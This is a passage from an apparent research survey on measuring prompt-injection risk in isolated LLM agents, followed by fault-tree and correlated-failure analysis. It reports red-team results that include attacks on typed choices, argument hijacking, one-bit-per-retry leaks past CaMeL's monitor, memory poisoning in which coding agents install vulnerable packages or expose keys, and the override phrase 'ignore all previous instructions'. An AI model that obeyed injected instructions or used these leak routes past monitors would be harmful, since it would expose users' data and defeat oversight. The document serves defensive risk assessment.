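The attacks shifted probabilities more often than they changed choices. On average, the probability of choosing the attacker's tool rose by 4.3 percentage points. Such shifts can affect any program that acts on the probabilities themselves, for example by sending uncertain cases to a person. Adding a demand to ignore all previous instructions, which strengthens attacks on some text-generating agents, reduced successes to zero.

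An automatic procedure then tried 24 rewrites of each attack, keeping a rewrite only if it raised Jev's reported probability for the attacker's tool. To rule out chance successes, Wu and Lim tested the resulting text with five fresh calls and counted a success only if at least three chose that tool. Successes rose from 9 to 18 of the 510 cases (1.8% to 3.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the final rate is wide, from 0% to 10%, because the successes cluster in a few attacker goals, so the cases carry less information than 510 unrelated ones would.

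The successes also depended on two features of the case. One was the initial margin, which is the probability of the safe option minus that of the attacker's option before any rewriting. Wu and Lim treated a margin of 0.1 or less as small.

| Initial margin | Attacker's text is part of a larger input | Attacker's text is most of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| Large | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

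The 1 in 468 result suggests that a clear question and plenty of trustworthy context could let very little influence pass by this route, but it needs confirmation on new cases because Wu and Lim formed the groups after the experiment. All 13 successes in the column for larger inputs involve the same attacker goal, dispatching emergency services. The small-margin group also includes cases where the attacker's option was ahead from the start, which partly explains its high success rate.

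The experiment covers one version of one product and only the first decision after Jev reads the hostile text. The procedure that rewrote the attacks could choose among only 72 combinations of wording, so 3.5% is not an upper limit. On the other hand, the experiment put the attacker's tool on every list, and a careful developer can leave harmful options off. But a developer can't remove the wrong answer from a yes-or-no question, and for the supplier's newsletter that answer books a meeting.

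Jacob and colleagues' type-directed design relies on the claim that numbers and fixed choices cannot carry an instruction, and Wu and Lim's results are compatible with it. The claim holds for what the planner reads, because the value "true" contains no instruction to follow. But hostile text can still cause a model to return "true" where "false" is correct, and the planner will act on the error. The damage depends on what the plan does with the value. A single wrong bit can lead the agent to book a meeting, or to release a payment if the plan makes the payment conditional on that bit.

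### Wrong values inside permitted actions

*PlanGuard* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent call an unrelated tool from "argument hijacking", in which the agent calls the correct tool with values the attacker chose. In its example, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and the agent deletes a system folder instead. Isolation blocks calls to unrelated tools but does not block the wrong values in a call to the correct tool.

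In a dual-LLM agent, the wrong value usually comes from the quarantined model, which might extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. It can also come from the agent's own storage. Dongol analyses an agent in which an injection overwrites a variable that the agent later sends. The agent then sends the secret in a planned message, so there is no extra tool call for the monitor to block.

Monitors are best at checking targets, such as recipients, account numbers and web addresses. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a rule that, broadly, lets a target pass if the user named it or if it comes from an identity field in a trusted tool's result, such as the address field of a contact list. An address that appears only in the body of an email does not pass, unless a separate rule delegates that choice. The protection depends on the tool filling in those fields accurately.

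No comparable rule exists for content. *SPILLWAY* identifies injected content sent to a legitimate recipient and injected text in an answer to the user as two effects that no check on targets can catch. For example, if the email assistant summarizes a supplier's offer for a colleague and includes a price that the attacker planted, the tool, the recipient and the plan are all still correct.

CaMeL checks each call against its policies when the call occurs, but these policies also cannot express requirements about how calls follow one another. A harmful sequence can therefore pass if each call is acceptable by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues set out to remove this limit.

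There is little evidence on wrong values, partly because testers tend not to count them, as Costa and colleagues did with falsified texts in the FIDES tests. The two successful attacks that Garby and colleagues recorded involved false payment details, but they don't count as deviations because the reference agent would have paid too. Neither study shows how often an injection can falsify a summary, a risk that no agent can avoid if it summarizes outside text.

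### Leaks through branches, refusals and retries

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it if something an outsider can observe depends on that secret. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that emails an outside address only when an account balance exceeds a threshold. The message contains nothing private, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks this program because the email call sits inside a branch whose condition reads the balance, so the monitor treats the call as dependent on a secret.

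CaMeL misses an indirect version of the same leak. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if an earlier comparison showed that the customer's balance was low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. For a rich customer, the program skips that branch, so the variable keeps both its value and its public label. A later step checks the variable and sends the email, and the monitor does not detect that the email depends on a secret.

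The flaw is a classic one in computer security, decades older than language models. A monitor that tracks only the lines that run cannot label a value that stayed the same because a line was skipped. Exploiting the flaw in CaMeL takes some luck, because the attacker doesn't write the program and has to find a plan that already follows this pattern. The example disproves the guarantee but doesn't show how often planners produce such programs.

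Refusals also leak information. CaMeL's monitor runs inside an interpreter, and an ordinary Python loop outside the tracked program restarts it after a failure. If a secret determines whether the monitor blocks an attempt, each attempt reveals one bit. Most systems that track information flow tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but CaMeL's loop can repeat the attempt. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who adapts each attempt could extract the whole secret bit by bit. A four-digit code would take 14 attempts.

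How much information leaks also depends on what the attacker can see. Dongol analyses an assistant that needs the user's approval for each message. If an approval covers whatever the next message contains, an injected call can send private data. If it covers only the exact text of a reply, the injected call goes through only when the private data happen to match that text. An attacker who sees only the messages then receives the same reply in every case, but one who can also time them can tell when the data match, because the reply arrives one step early. Visible error messages and logs can similarly reveal refusals.

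A refused call never becomes an action, so testers who compare only completed actions with those of the reference agent will miss these leaks. They also need to record refusals, retries and timing.

### Memory and messages between agents

Planners often treat an agent's stored memory and messages from other agents as trusted. An injection can therefore succeed if one component stores or forwards untrusted text and another later reads it as an instruction. The damage may occur long after the quarantined model first handled the text.

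The job-applicant attack on three connected CaMeL agents used this route. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems with CaMeL in each agent, every attack that still succeeded also used it. The success rate was 0.5% with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero with three other models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the weakness is general. They assume that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and then pass the result to another tool, where "tools" include other agents. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, the agent with that tool has a subordinate or a superior. If it has a subordinate, it can include the data in its instructions to the subordinate. If it has only a superior, the superior can receive the data and include them in its next instruction. Either way, a user can make a request for which untrusted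 data shape an agent's plan. The proof doesn't show how often users make such requests.

One remedy gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This prevents untrusted data from introducing new instructions, although the data can still affect which of the plan's existing instructions an agent follows. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points.

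*PEAR* (2025) reports much higher success rates, mostly above 60%, for attacks on the messages between a planner and the agents that carry out its steps. The attacker in those tests corrupts the messages directly, so these rates measure the chance of success once a message is corrupt. The rates from Peters-Gill and colleagues also include the chance that hostile text gets into a message.

Influence through memory needs the same careful assessment. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tracks whether an agent encounters an injection, retains it, and adopts it in a later decision. Each stage can fail independently. For example, an agent may store a rule and never apply it.

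In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) focused on adoption. They planted instructions in files that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, read at the start of a session or during it, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

| Planted instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
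|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install a package version with known vulnerabilities | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The models were most vulnerable to instructions that looked like ordinary project settings or preferences. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it told the user to install the package instead of doing so itself. It still accepted the instruction as legitimate and copied it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

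An injected instruction can remain in a project after an agent refuses to follow it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row with the same planted text, the text remained at the end of 29 of 30 sequences with Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to warn the user and leave the file alone. A weaker model that took over in a later session could then follow it. Earlier sessions can also make later ones more vulnerable. Haiku added the key-exposing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because the code was already in the project and so seemed less suspicious.

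The studies disagree about how easily untrusted text gets into memory and whether it stays there. In a preliminary exploration, Gadgil and colleagues found that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own files. *AgentWorm* reports that, on average across five models, only 23% of attempts failed at this stage. It also reports that agents never removed the text once they had stored it, whereas GPT-5.2 deleted the key-exposing instruction in all ten of Gadgil and colleagues' repeated sequences. The studies used different agents and different attacks, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to other systems.

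### Errors that put raw text in front of the planner

Ordinary mistakes can undo the separation. A developer might mark a calendar field as trusted even though outsiders can fill it in, or send the planner an error message that quotes the email that caused it.

After such a mistake, the agent is no safer than one without isolation, and the outcome depends on the model and the attack. On the multi-agent benchmark without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, not immunity to stronger ones. Jacob and colleagues' injected bug reports nearly always worked on an undefended agent, which supports this caution.

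Developers can also put a working safeguard in the wrong place. Wang tested a keyword filter on what agents write to memory, a classifier for outgoing requests, markers around documents, and all three together. The attacker had not adapted to any of these defences, yet attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat through web pages and tool results succeeded in every run under all four conditions, with eight runs per combination. Wang attributes this mainly to where the defences were placed. For example, the classifier inspected outgoing requests, but the injection arrived in incoming results.

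Tests of one route can also miss injections that succeed through another. DeepSeek Chat ignored all 24 injections that Wang placed in stored memory but obeyed all 8 that arrived in tool results, so a test of memory alone would have made the model look safe.

All these experiments measure what happens after a mistake. Estimating the residual risk also requires the probability that a deployed agent contains such a mistake, which depends more on the developer's code and configuration than on the model.

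### Routes, safeguards and evidence

The safeguards in the table are those that could stop an attack on each route. Not every agent has all of them.

| Route | Safeguards the attack must pass | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free text to the planner | Rewriting by the quarantined model; the planner's own resistance; policy monitor | Injections survived a summary in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, with 8 to 20 runs each (Wang) |
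| False answer that selects a branch | Accuracy of the quarantined model; redundant checks; a plan without harmful branches; policy monitor | Two attacks demonstrated against redundant checks, with no general rate (Foerster and colleagues) |
| Choice from a fixed list | Accuracy of the choosing model; a list without harmful options; policy monitor | 1.8% of 510 cases, and 3.5% after 24 adaptive queries (Wu and Lim) |
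| Wrong value in a permitted action | Accuracy of the quarantined model; checks on recipients and other targets; the user's own review | 2 of 1,296 runs, both closer to fraud than to deviation (Garby and colleagues); falsified content largely unmeasured |
| Leaks through branches, refusals and retries | Labels that cover skipped branches; limits on retries; concealment of refusals and timing | A gap in CaMeL shown by example (Garby and colleagues); a timing leak shown in a formal model (Dongol); no rates |
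| Messages between agents | Separate channel for data; the receiving planner's resistance; policy monitor | 0.2% on average with CaMeL in each agent, and no successes in 949 attempts per model with a separate channel (Peters-Gill and colleagues) |
| Memory | Refusal to store the text; later removal; resistance of the model that reads it; policy monitor | 0% to 100% once the text is in memory, with ten trials each (Gadgil and colleagues); conflicting results on how easily it gets there |
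| Coding or configuration error | Code review and testing; the planner's own resistance; policy monitor | 0% to 36.1% on a benchmark without isolation, depending on the model (Peters-Gill and colleagues); frequency of errors unmeasured |

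## How does a fault tree turn these routes into a probability?

Most routes into an isolated agent have several safeguards, so testing one safeguard doesn't show how often an injection gets past them all. A fault tree is a diagram of the failures that must coincide to cause one unwanted event. An analyst can then combine the probabilities of those failures into a probability for the event.

Fault tree analysis comes from engineering. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is based on a course that more than 200 staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken since 1975. The 1981 handbook had become the leading technical source on the subject by 2002, when NASA published *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. NASA had avoided such calculations for years after one gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it returned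 to them only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### From one failure to its causes

The analyst first defines the top event, the failure whose probability the tree is used to calculate. Vesely and colleagues warn that an overly general top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while an overly specific one gives too narrow a view of the system. Three trees were enough to cover the whole Minuteman missile system. Their top events were an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

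The analyst then works backwards, asking what would directly cause the top event, what would cause each of those causes, and so on, until reaching the basic events, which are ideally failures that somebody has data on. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

In one of the handbook's examples, two pumps supply water to a reactor through a single valve. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, with the valve failure as one input and an AND gate for the two pump failures as the other.

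A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the valve failing alone and both pumps failing together. The valve and one pump failing together would also stop the water, but that set isn't minimal because the valve failure is enough by itself.

Minimal cut sets turn the diagram into arithmetic. If the failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its basic events. Adding up the cut sets gives an upper bound on the probability of the top event:

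P(top event) ≤ Σᵢ P(cut set i)

The sum can be too high because it counts an occasion twice when two cut sets occur at once. The excess is generally within 10% if the total is below 0.1, so analysts usually take the sum as the estimate.

Vesely and colleagues calculate the probability that a tank bursts, which happens if its pump runs for more than 60 seconds. Two failures can each burst the tank alone. A defect in the tank has a probability of 0.000005, and a relay that fails to cut the pump's power has a probability of 0.00003. The other three cut sets each require both the pressure switch and one other part to fail. The most likely of these has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001, so the three add almost nothing to the total. The relay accounts for 86% of the total and the tank defect for 14%.

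Minimal cut sets can also help identify the actual causes of a particular failure, as Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) show in *Actual causality in fault trees*. A developer whose logs record the basic events could use this method to work out which route an injection took.

### A tree for the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant's planner can read two kinds of answer from the quarantined model. One is short free text, which first goes through a filter that looks for instructions. The other is a choice from a fixed list, such as "true" or "false". A configuration error could also let the planner read the raw email.

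The top event is that the assistant, given one injected email, takes a harmful action that its reference agent would not. This is narrower than deviation because it excludes harmless differences, such as a stray calendar entry. All the probabilities in the tree are invented, although the 0.02 for a wrong choice is close to the 1.8% that Wu and Lim measured for one commercial model.

```
Harmful deviation, per injected email (OR)         0.0011
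|
|-- Text route (AND)                               0.0001
|     Quarantined model obeys the injection        0.10
|     Filter misses it                             0.10
|     Planner follows it                           0.20
|     Monitor admits the resulting call            0.05
|
|-- Typed route (AND)                              0.001
|     Quarantined model returns a wrong choice     0.02
|     Choice leads to a harmful permitted action   0.05
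|
|-- Bypass route (AND)                             0.000005
      Raw text reaches the planner                 0.0005
      Planner follows it                           0.20
      Monitor admits the resulting call            0.05
```

Each route is one minimal cut set, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its basic events. The three products add up to 0.001105, or about one harmful deviation per 900 injected emails. The typed route accounts for 90% of this total, the text route for 9% and the bypass route for 0.5%. The text and bypass routes share two basic events, so there is a little double counting, but removing all of it would lower the total by only about 0.01%.

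The typed route accounts for most of the probability, even though its first step fails less often than any step of the text route. An attack on the text route has to get past four safeguards, while an attack on the typed route only has to cause a wrong choice that the plan then acts on.

Vesely and colleagues suggest ranking cut sets without probabilities by putting those with the fewest events first. This shortcut works reasonably well for machinery. If each part fails about once in a thousand times, every additional part makes a cut set about a thousand times less likely. For the email assistant, the shortcut would rank the bypass route, with three events, above the text route, with four. But the text route is 20 times as likely, because the models and the filter fail once in every five or ten attempts. At those failure rates, adding a second filter to an agent reduces risk far less than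 adding a second pump to a reactor.

"Monitor admits the resulting call" can occur even when the monitor is working properly. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure, in which a component stops working properly, from the broader notion of a fault. Their example is a drawbridge that works properly but opens at the wrong time because its attendant gives the command then. Similarly, a working monitor may allow a harmful email because its policy permits that recipient. To get the 0.05, a tester would therefore need to submit the calls that injections actually produce and count how many the policy lets through, since checking the monitor's code for bugs would not give that number.

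### What each improvement would gain

The importance of a basic event is the share of the total probability that comes from cut sets containing it. Halving the event's probability lowers the total by half that share.

| Basic event | Base figure | Importance | Total after halving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model obeys | 0.10 | 9.0% | 0.001055 | 4.5% |
| Filter misses | 0.10 | 9.0% | 0.001055 | 4.5% |
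| Planner follows (text and bypass) | 0.20 | 9.5% | 0.001053 | 4.8% |
| Monitor admits (text and bypass) | 0.05 | 9.5% | 0.001053 | 4.8% |
| Wrong choice returned | 0.02 | 90.5% | 0.000605 | 45.2% |
| Choice leads to a harmful permitted action | 0.05 | 90.5% | 0.000605 | 45.2% |
| Raw text reaches the planner | 0.0005 | 0.5% | 0.001103 | 0.2% |

The importances add up to more than 100% because every event on a route gets credit for the whole route.

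Halving all four figures on the text route would reduce the total by only 9%, while halving either figure on the typed route would reduce it by 45%. Halving the second typed-route figure may not require a better model, because the developer could remove harmful options from the list or stop the plan from making a payment based on a single true-or-false answer.

Vesely and colleagues use the term "minimal path set" for a smallest set of basic events that a developer would have to rule out completely to make the top event impossible. The email tree has eight of these sets, and each contains at least two events, so perfecting a single safeguard would not be enough. For example, the top event would be impossible if the quarantined model never returned a wrong choice and the monitor never admitted a harmful call.

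In other systems, every attack path depends on a shared condition that one control can block. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack with three families of paths, all of which require the same six conditions. One condition is that the surrounding software grants the agent an effective action, so a reliable authorization gate outside the model would block every path. The paper uses "cut set" for a set of events that a defender can remove to stop the attack, which the handbook calls a path set. It also states that its logical expressions "are not probability products".

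#### How much the inputs matter

Vesely and colleagues expect a fault tree to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. In the email tree, for example, if each of the two figures on the typed route could be three times too high or too low, the probability of that route could be anywhere between about 0.0001 and 0.009. At the low end, it is about as likely as the text route, so the ranking of the routes also depends on the guesses. An analyst can show this uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges and reporting the spread of the totals.

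A quicker check is to set one input very high and see how much the total changes. For example, nobody has measured how often configuration errors expose a planner to raw text. Raising the assumed figure of 0.0005 tenfold would increase the total by only 4%, but raising it a hundredfold would increase the total by 45%.

The average can also hide large differences between deployments, because a configuration error usually persists until somebody fixes it. Suppose one deployment in 2,000 passes every email to its planner unfiltered. Averaged over all deployments, the probability that an email reaches the planner unfiltered is still 0.0005. But in the affected deployment, about 1.1% of injected emails would cause a harmful deviation, ten times the average. The average is useful to a company that runs thousands of assistants, but a single user faces either the ordinary risk or the much larger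 one.

### Attack trees and their scores

An attack tree has the same gates as a fault tree, but it starts from an attacker's goal, such as stealing customer records, and breaks it into the steps an attacker would take. Analysts can attach quantities other than probability to these steps. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes a logic for attack trees that also handles the cost of an attack and the skill of the attacker. These figures help when nobody knows how often an attack will happen but an expert can judge how hard it would be.

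#### MATRA's ratings

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term memories. In its scenario, a developer who runs a booking platform lets the agent answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. The attacker has to both control the model's behavior and get the data out.

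For each way of achieving an objective, the analyst makes two judgements on a scale of low, moderate and high:

- how well the attacker's capability matches the skill required
- how likely the attempt is to succeed against the existing controls

A lookup table combines the two into one likelihood. Each objective gets the highest likelihood among the ways to achieve it, because the attacker can pick the easiest. The lowest of these becomes the overall likelihood, because the attacker has to achieve every objective. The system's owner rates the impact on the same three-step scale, and a second table combines that rating with the overall likelihood into a score from 1 to 9.

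The data theft scores 9 in OpenClaw's default configuration. Running the agent's shell commands in a sandbox without network access blocks one way to send the data out, but the score stays at 9 because the agent can still email the records or put them in an image address that the Telegram app loads automatically. Restricting email recipients and removing links that carry data lower the score to 3. The likelihood of a successful injection stays "high" throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

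MATRA also covers accidents. In one, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. This accident scores 6, or 3 if the agent has read-only access to the database. A reference agent could make the same mistake, so it would not count as a deviation, but it would still harm the developer's customers.

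#### Scores borrowed from software vulnerabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, study a medical assistant built around a language model. Their trees start from three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. The likelihood figures come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. Its exploitability score is

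E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

where the four factors stand for the access an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Nagaraja and Bahsi match each attack step to a published vulnerability that resembles it and take over its ratings.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's prompt injection path has two stages. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, then delivers the injection. The path also includes authorized users who type in hostile text, so it is broader than prompt injection by a third party. The easiest way to complete the first stage is to take over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. The second stage also scores 3.89. As in MATRA, when any one of several steps is enough, the highest score counts, and when all are required, the lowest counts. The path therefore scores 3.89. They then add the impact score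 once, at the goal. The impact score for corrupted medical advice is 3.60, which gives a final score of 7.5 out of 10.

They also recalculate the path's exploitability with defences in place. It falls to 2.22 with guardrails on the injection stage and to 1.62 with every entry point hardened. Doing both also gives 1.62, because only the stage that is harder to exploit counts.

One rule in this method overstates the benefit of a partial defence. The injection stage is rated by the complexity of most of its entry points, and a tie counts as high complexity. In an illustration with two entry points, hardening one therefore lowers the stage's score, although the attacker could use the other. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the treatment of ties conservative, but it makes the system appear safer, because high complexity means lower exploitability.

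#### What the scores leave out

| | Email fault tree | MATRA | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that must all succeed | Multiply | Take the lowest | Take the lowest |
| Alternative routes | Add | Take the highest | Take the highest |
| Source of the likelihoods | Invented | Expert judgement | Published ratings of similar software flaws |
| Source of the impact | Not scored | Rating by the system's owner | Set by the authors for each goal |
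| Result | Probability per injected email | Score from 1 to 9 | Score from 0 to 10 |

Neither attack-tree study measured how often an attack succeeds. MATRA bases its description of the system on verifiable facts, such as which tools run inside the sandbox, but its likelihoods are judgements. Van hamme and colleagues suggest calibrating them with test results or operational logs. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability ratings from documented flaws in other programs, but deciding which of those flaws resemble a prompt injection is still a judgement, and the ratings describe how easy an attack is rather than how often it works.

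The difference in arithmetic can change which defence looks most urgent. If the email tree took the lowest figure on each route and then the highest across routes, the text route would score 0.05, the typed route 0.02 and the bypass route 0.0005. The text route would rank first, although it contributes only 9% of the total in the fault tree, because taking the lowest figure leaves out the other three safeguards on that route.

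Taking the highest figure across routes can instead make the total too low, because ten equally likely routes score the same as one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, and they recommend looking at all feasible attacks as well as the easiest one.

These scores are still useful for comparing defences before a system exists. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe theirs as mainly a tool for ranking, and many of their paths score close to 7.5 despite quite different weaknesses. But an analyst can't multiply a score of 7.5, or a "high" likelihood, by the number of injected emails to estimate how many will cause harm.

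### Routes, order and loops that the tree omits

The sum of the cut sets' probabilities is an upper bound only for the routes in the tree. Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in a tree are "not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst finds credible. In the pressure tank example, their students often skipped the steps between the burst tank and the pressure switch, and so missed the relay that accounts for 86% of the risk.

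The email tree leaves out several known routes, including memory and wrong values in permitted actions. Suppose the quarantined model extracts an attacker's address from 2% of injected emails, and the check on recipients misses 10% of these. This route would add 0.002 to the total, nearly tripling it. Leaving a route out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so an analyst who has no information about a route can instead include it as what the handbook calls an undeveloped event and try a range of values.

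An ordinary AND gate also ignores the order of events. When the assistant reads one injected email and writes one message to a client in the same session, the injection can corrupt the message only if the assistant reads the email first. If both orders are equally likely, an ordinary AND gate gives twice the correct probability. A priority AND gate corrects this because its output occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. Vesely and colleagues found that engineers seldom need one. Fault trees for agents need one more often, since everything an agent does can depend on what it has already read.

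Loops are harder to handle because the tree covers one pass through the assistant, while an agent that plans one action at a time may read untrusted text at every step. If each of 20 steps carried the same independent risk of 0.0011, the chance of at least one harmful deviation would be about 2.2%. But the steps aren't independent, because a wrong choice at one step changes what the agent reads and does at the next.

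An analyst can copy the tree for each step and connect the copies, but the number of cut sets grows quickly. If an agent can store an injection at one of 20 steps and obey it at a later one, there are 190 possible pairs of steps. Vesely and colleagues mention that even a tree for ordinary machinery, with 299 basic events, had more than 64 million cut sets. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that CVSS also has no direct way to represent loops between agents and tools.

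### The independence behind each product

The sum of the routes' probabilities is an upper bound as long as no route's probability is too low. But if the safeguards tend to fail on the same emails, multiplying the probabilities of the events within a route gives too low a figure, and the sum may be too low as well.

Vesely and colleagues are most cautious about trees in which no single event can cause the top event, such as the email tree. They regard the calculated total for such a tree as the best the design could achieve, which is useful for comparing designs but may be far below the true value. The text route is the most susceptible to underestimation because its estimate is the product of four figures. Its true probability can't exceed 0.05, the probability of its least likely event, but that limit is 500 times the product.

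The multiplication is exact if each figure applies to cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. Vesely and colleagues therefore label the second input of such a gate "B given the occurrence of A". For the text route, this means testing the filter on answers from a quarantined model that has obeyed an injection, and testing the planner on answers that the filter has missed. Measuring each safeguard separately on a general collection of attacks gives different figures. If the filter missed 50% rather than 10% of the injections that the quarantined model obeys, the text route would become five times as likely and the total would rise from 0.0011 to 0.0015.

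## Why do safeguards fail together, and how is that calculated?

A text that fools one safeguard is often good at fooling the next. For two safeguards, multiplying their miss rates and then correcting for the correlation between their failures gives the exact probability that both miss an attack. It is harder to measure that correlation and to know whether it will hold when the safeguards or the attacks change.

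### The formula for two safeguards

Suppose two safeguards examine the same injected emails, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each one misses. The joint miss rate, which is the share that both miss, is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the safeguards fail independently. In the second, φ (the phi coefficient) is the correlation between the two yes-or-no records of which emails each safeguard missed. The square root is the product of the two records' standard deviations, and it turns the correlation back into a probability. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that just multiplying the miss rates assumes φ is zero.

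For example, if each safeguard misses 100 of 1,000 emails and their misses are independent, about 10 emails would get past both. If testers count 49 instead, φ is (0.049 − 0.010) / 0.09, or 0.43. The second safeguard is still worth having because it stops 51 of the 100 emails that the first one misses, although it would have stopped about 90 if the misses were independent.

The miss rates limit how large φ can be, because two safeguards can't jointly miss more emails than the better one misses alone. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum when p₁ is the smaller rate:

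φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

Only safeguards with equal miss rates can reach a φ of 1. If one misses 2% of emails and the other 20%, the maximum φ is 0.29. At that maximum, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses and therefore adds nothing, even though a correlation of 0.29 may look weak. Yang reports φ as a share of its maximum for this reason. φ also has a lower limit because the joint miss rate can't be negative. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, that limit is −0.11.

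The formula also applies only when both safeguards examine the same input. In the email assistant, the filter reads the quarantined model's answer, which may word the injection differently from the email. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that this problem arises whenever an earlier safeguard changes what a later one receives. A tester can avoid it by measuring how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed, and multiplying that by the first one's failure rate. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, a φ of 0.43 means the second misses 48.7% of what the first misses.

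With three safeguards, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate how often all three fail together. For example, an agent might receive four equally common kinds of email. All three safeguards miss the first kind, and each of the other kinds gets past a different single safeguard. Each safeguard then misses half of the emails, both safeguards in any pair miss the same quarter, and φ is zero for every pair. Multiplying the three miss rates gives one in eight, but all three safeguards miss one email in four.

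### What makes safeguards miss the same attacks

One reason safeguards fail together is shared training. If a developer builds the quarantined model and the filter from the same base model, an injection in a language the base model handles badly may get past both. Safeguards can also fail together without any common training data. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven jailbreak defences, most of which had no training data in common, but all of which protected the same language model. They argue that an input that pushes this model away from its usual safe responses is also likely to mislead detectors that rely on the model's word probabilities or internal state.

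The two safeguards may also receive the same persuasive words, so an injection that opens with "This message has passed security screening" could work on both the quarantined model and the filter. Other emails, such as the ambiguous "Please treat this message as a meeting request", are hard for any reader to judge. Finally, a single attacker writes the text that both safeguards have to catch, and may test drafts on similar safeguards before sending one.

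We can't tell from φ which of these causes is responsible. Yang measured correlations between language models that judge agents' actions, but could not separate the effect of difficult cases from that of similarity between the judges. The cause matters when choosing a repair, because building the filter on a different base model would help if the problem is shared training, but would not make an ambiguous email clearer.

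### Hard inputs are enough to cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that failures coincide whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the components have nothing else in common. They were studying a technique in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Their model covers all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. The model draws programs at random from this population, so any two fail independently on a given input.

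The same reasoning applies to safeguards that developers build separately. In this invented example, 10% of injected emails are hard and the rest are easy.

| | Hard emails (10%) | Easy emails (90%) | All emails | Product of overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard misses | 70% | 3.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Two safeguards both miss | 49% | 0.11% | 5% | 1% |
| Three safeguards all miss | 34% | 0.004% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

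Within each group, the safeguards fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates gives the correct joint rate. Across all emails, 5% get past both safeguards, five times the product of their overall miss rates. This is because an email that gets past the first safeguard is more likely to be a hard one. Hard emails are 10% of the total but account for 70% of the first safeguard's misses. The second safeguard therefore misses half of the emails that get past the first.

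Eckhardt and Lee's result for two components is

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ,

where the average and variance are taken over the inputs the system receives. In the example this is 0.01 + 0.04, which corresponds to a φ of 0.44. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee consider that unlikely in most applications.

Even when safeguards rarely fail, multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. The error is larger when those rare failures are concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%. Multiplication would predict 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low.

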